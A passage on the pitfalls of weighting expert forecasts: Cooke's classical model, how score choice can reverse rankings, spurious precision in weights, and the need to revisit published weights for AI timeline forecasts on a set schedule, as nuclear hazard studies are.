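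The choice of score can reverse a ranking in the same way. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, compares two weather forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days. Both use each of ten probabilities (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) on 100 days. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above.

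The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly miscalibrated, so the classical model gives the first more weight. But a standard score based on squared errors gives the first 0.665 and the second 0.835, where higher is better, because the second separates wet days from dry ones perfectly. Both scores are defensible, so an analyst who already knows which forecaster has the preferred view on the target could choose the score that ranks that forecaster higher.

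Rule-based schemes don't remove this freedom entirely. Cooke and Goossens say that nobody can adjust the classical model's performance measures for "extra-scientific expediency", but that the analyst does choose some of the settings. In one study of gas pipelines, analysts split the panel and its questions into a corrosion group and an environmental group after the fact. The split may have been sensible, since the two subjects need different expertise, but it could have affected which experts got weight. The anonymised data are available on request, so a sceptic can check whether it did.

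Precise-looking weights can also give readers too much confidence. In one study that Cooke examines, with eight experts and 23 calibration questions, the formula gave two of the experts weights of 0.7683 and 0.2317. Depending on which single question was left out, the larger weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 and the smaller from 0 to 0.59. Cooke uses these figures to argue against tests that leave out one question at a time, but they are equally good evidence that most of the four decimal places are meaningless.

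He also calculates how often a short test wrongly ranks an overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, above a perfectly calibrated one. With ten questions, the overconfident expert has a 14% chance of getting the higher score for statistical accuracy, and with five questions the chance is 24%. An analyst could show this uncertainty by publishing a range for each weight and the resulting range of combined forecasts.

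### Weights that outlast their evidence

Published weights can stay in use long after the evidence behind them has changed. Epoch AI set the weights in its review before the Metaculus median moved to an earlier date and before data corrected Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress. It says it hopes to revisit the review but gives no date or condition for doing so. A reader who reuses the average weights today is relying on the staff's opinion of models and forecasts that are now out of date.

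Earthquake specialists have a procedure for this. The NRC treats every study as a snapshot and recommends checking it by carrying out a smaller study with current information. The people doing the check then ask six questions:

- Have the data, models or methods changed?
- Would those changes alter the inputs to the calculation?
- Has the average hazard changed?
- Have the technical reasons for the result changed, even if the result has not?
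- How does the new hazard compare with what the plant was designed for?
- Would the resulting risk exceed the safety target?

Depending on the answers, they keep the study, revise part of it or replace it.

The question about technical reasons is especially useful for weighted forecasts, because a change in a model's forecast can cancel out a change in its weight. The other four models in Epoch AI's review have a combined probability of about 11% by 2050. Suppose new data raised the biological anchors probability from 47% to 70%, and the staff cut that model's weight from 0.50 to 0.30 because they had lost confidence in it. The combined forecast would still be about 29%, so anyone watching only that number would miss both changes.

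The US Department of Energy requires a check of the hazard studies for its nuclear facilities at least every ten years. AI forecasts need checking much more often, because the median forecast in AI Impacts' survey moved by 13 years between its 2022 and 2023 rounds. An organisation that publishes weights for AI timelines could also publish a review date and the developments that would trigger an earlier review, such as a correction to METR's time horizons or a new version of a model on the list.
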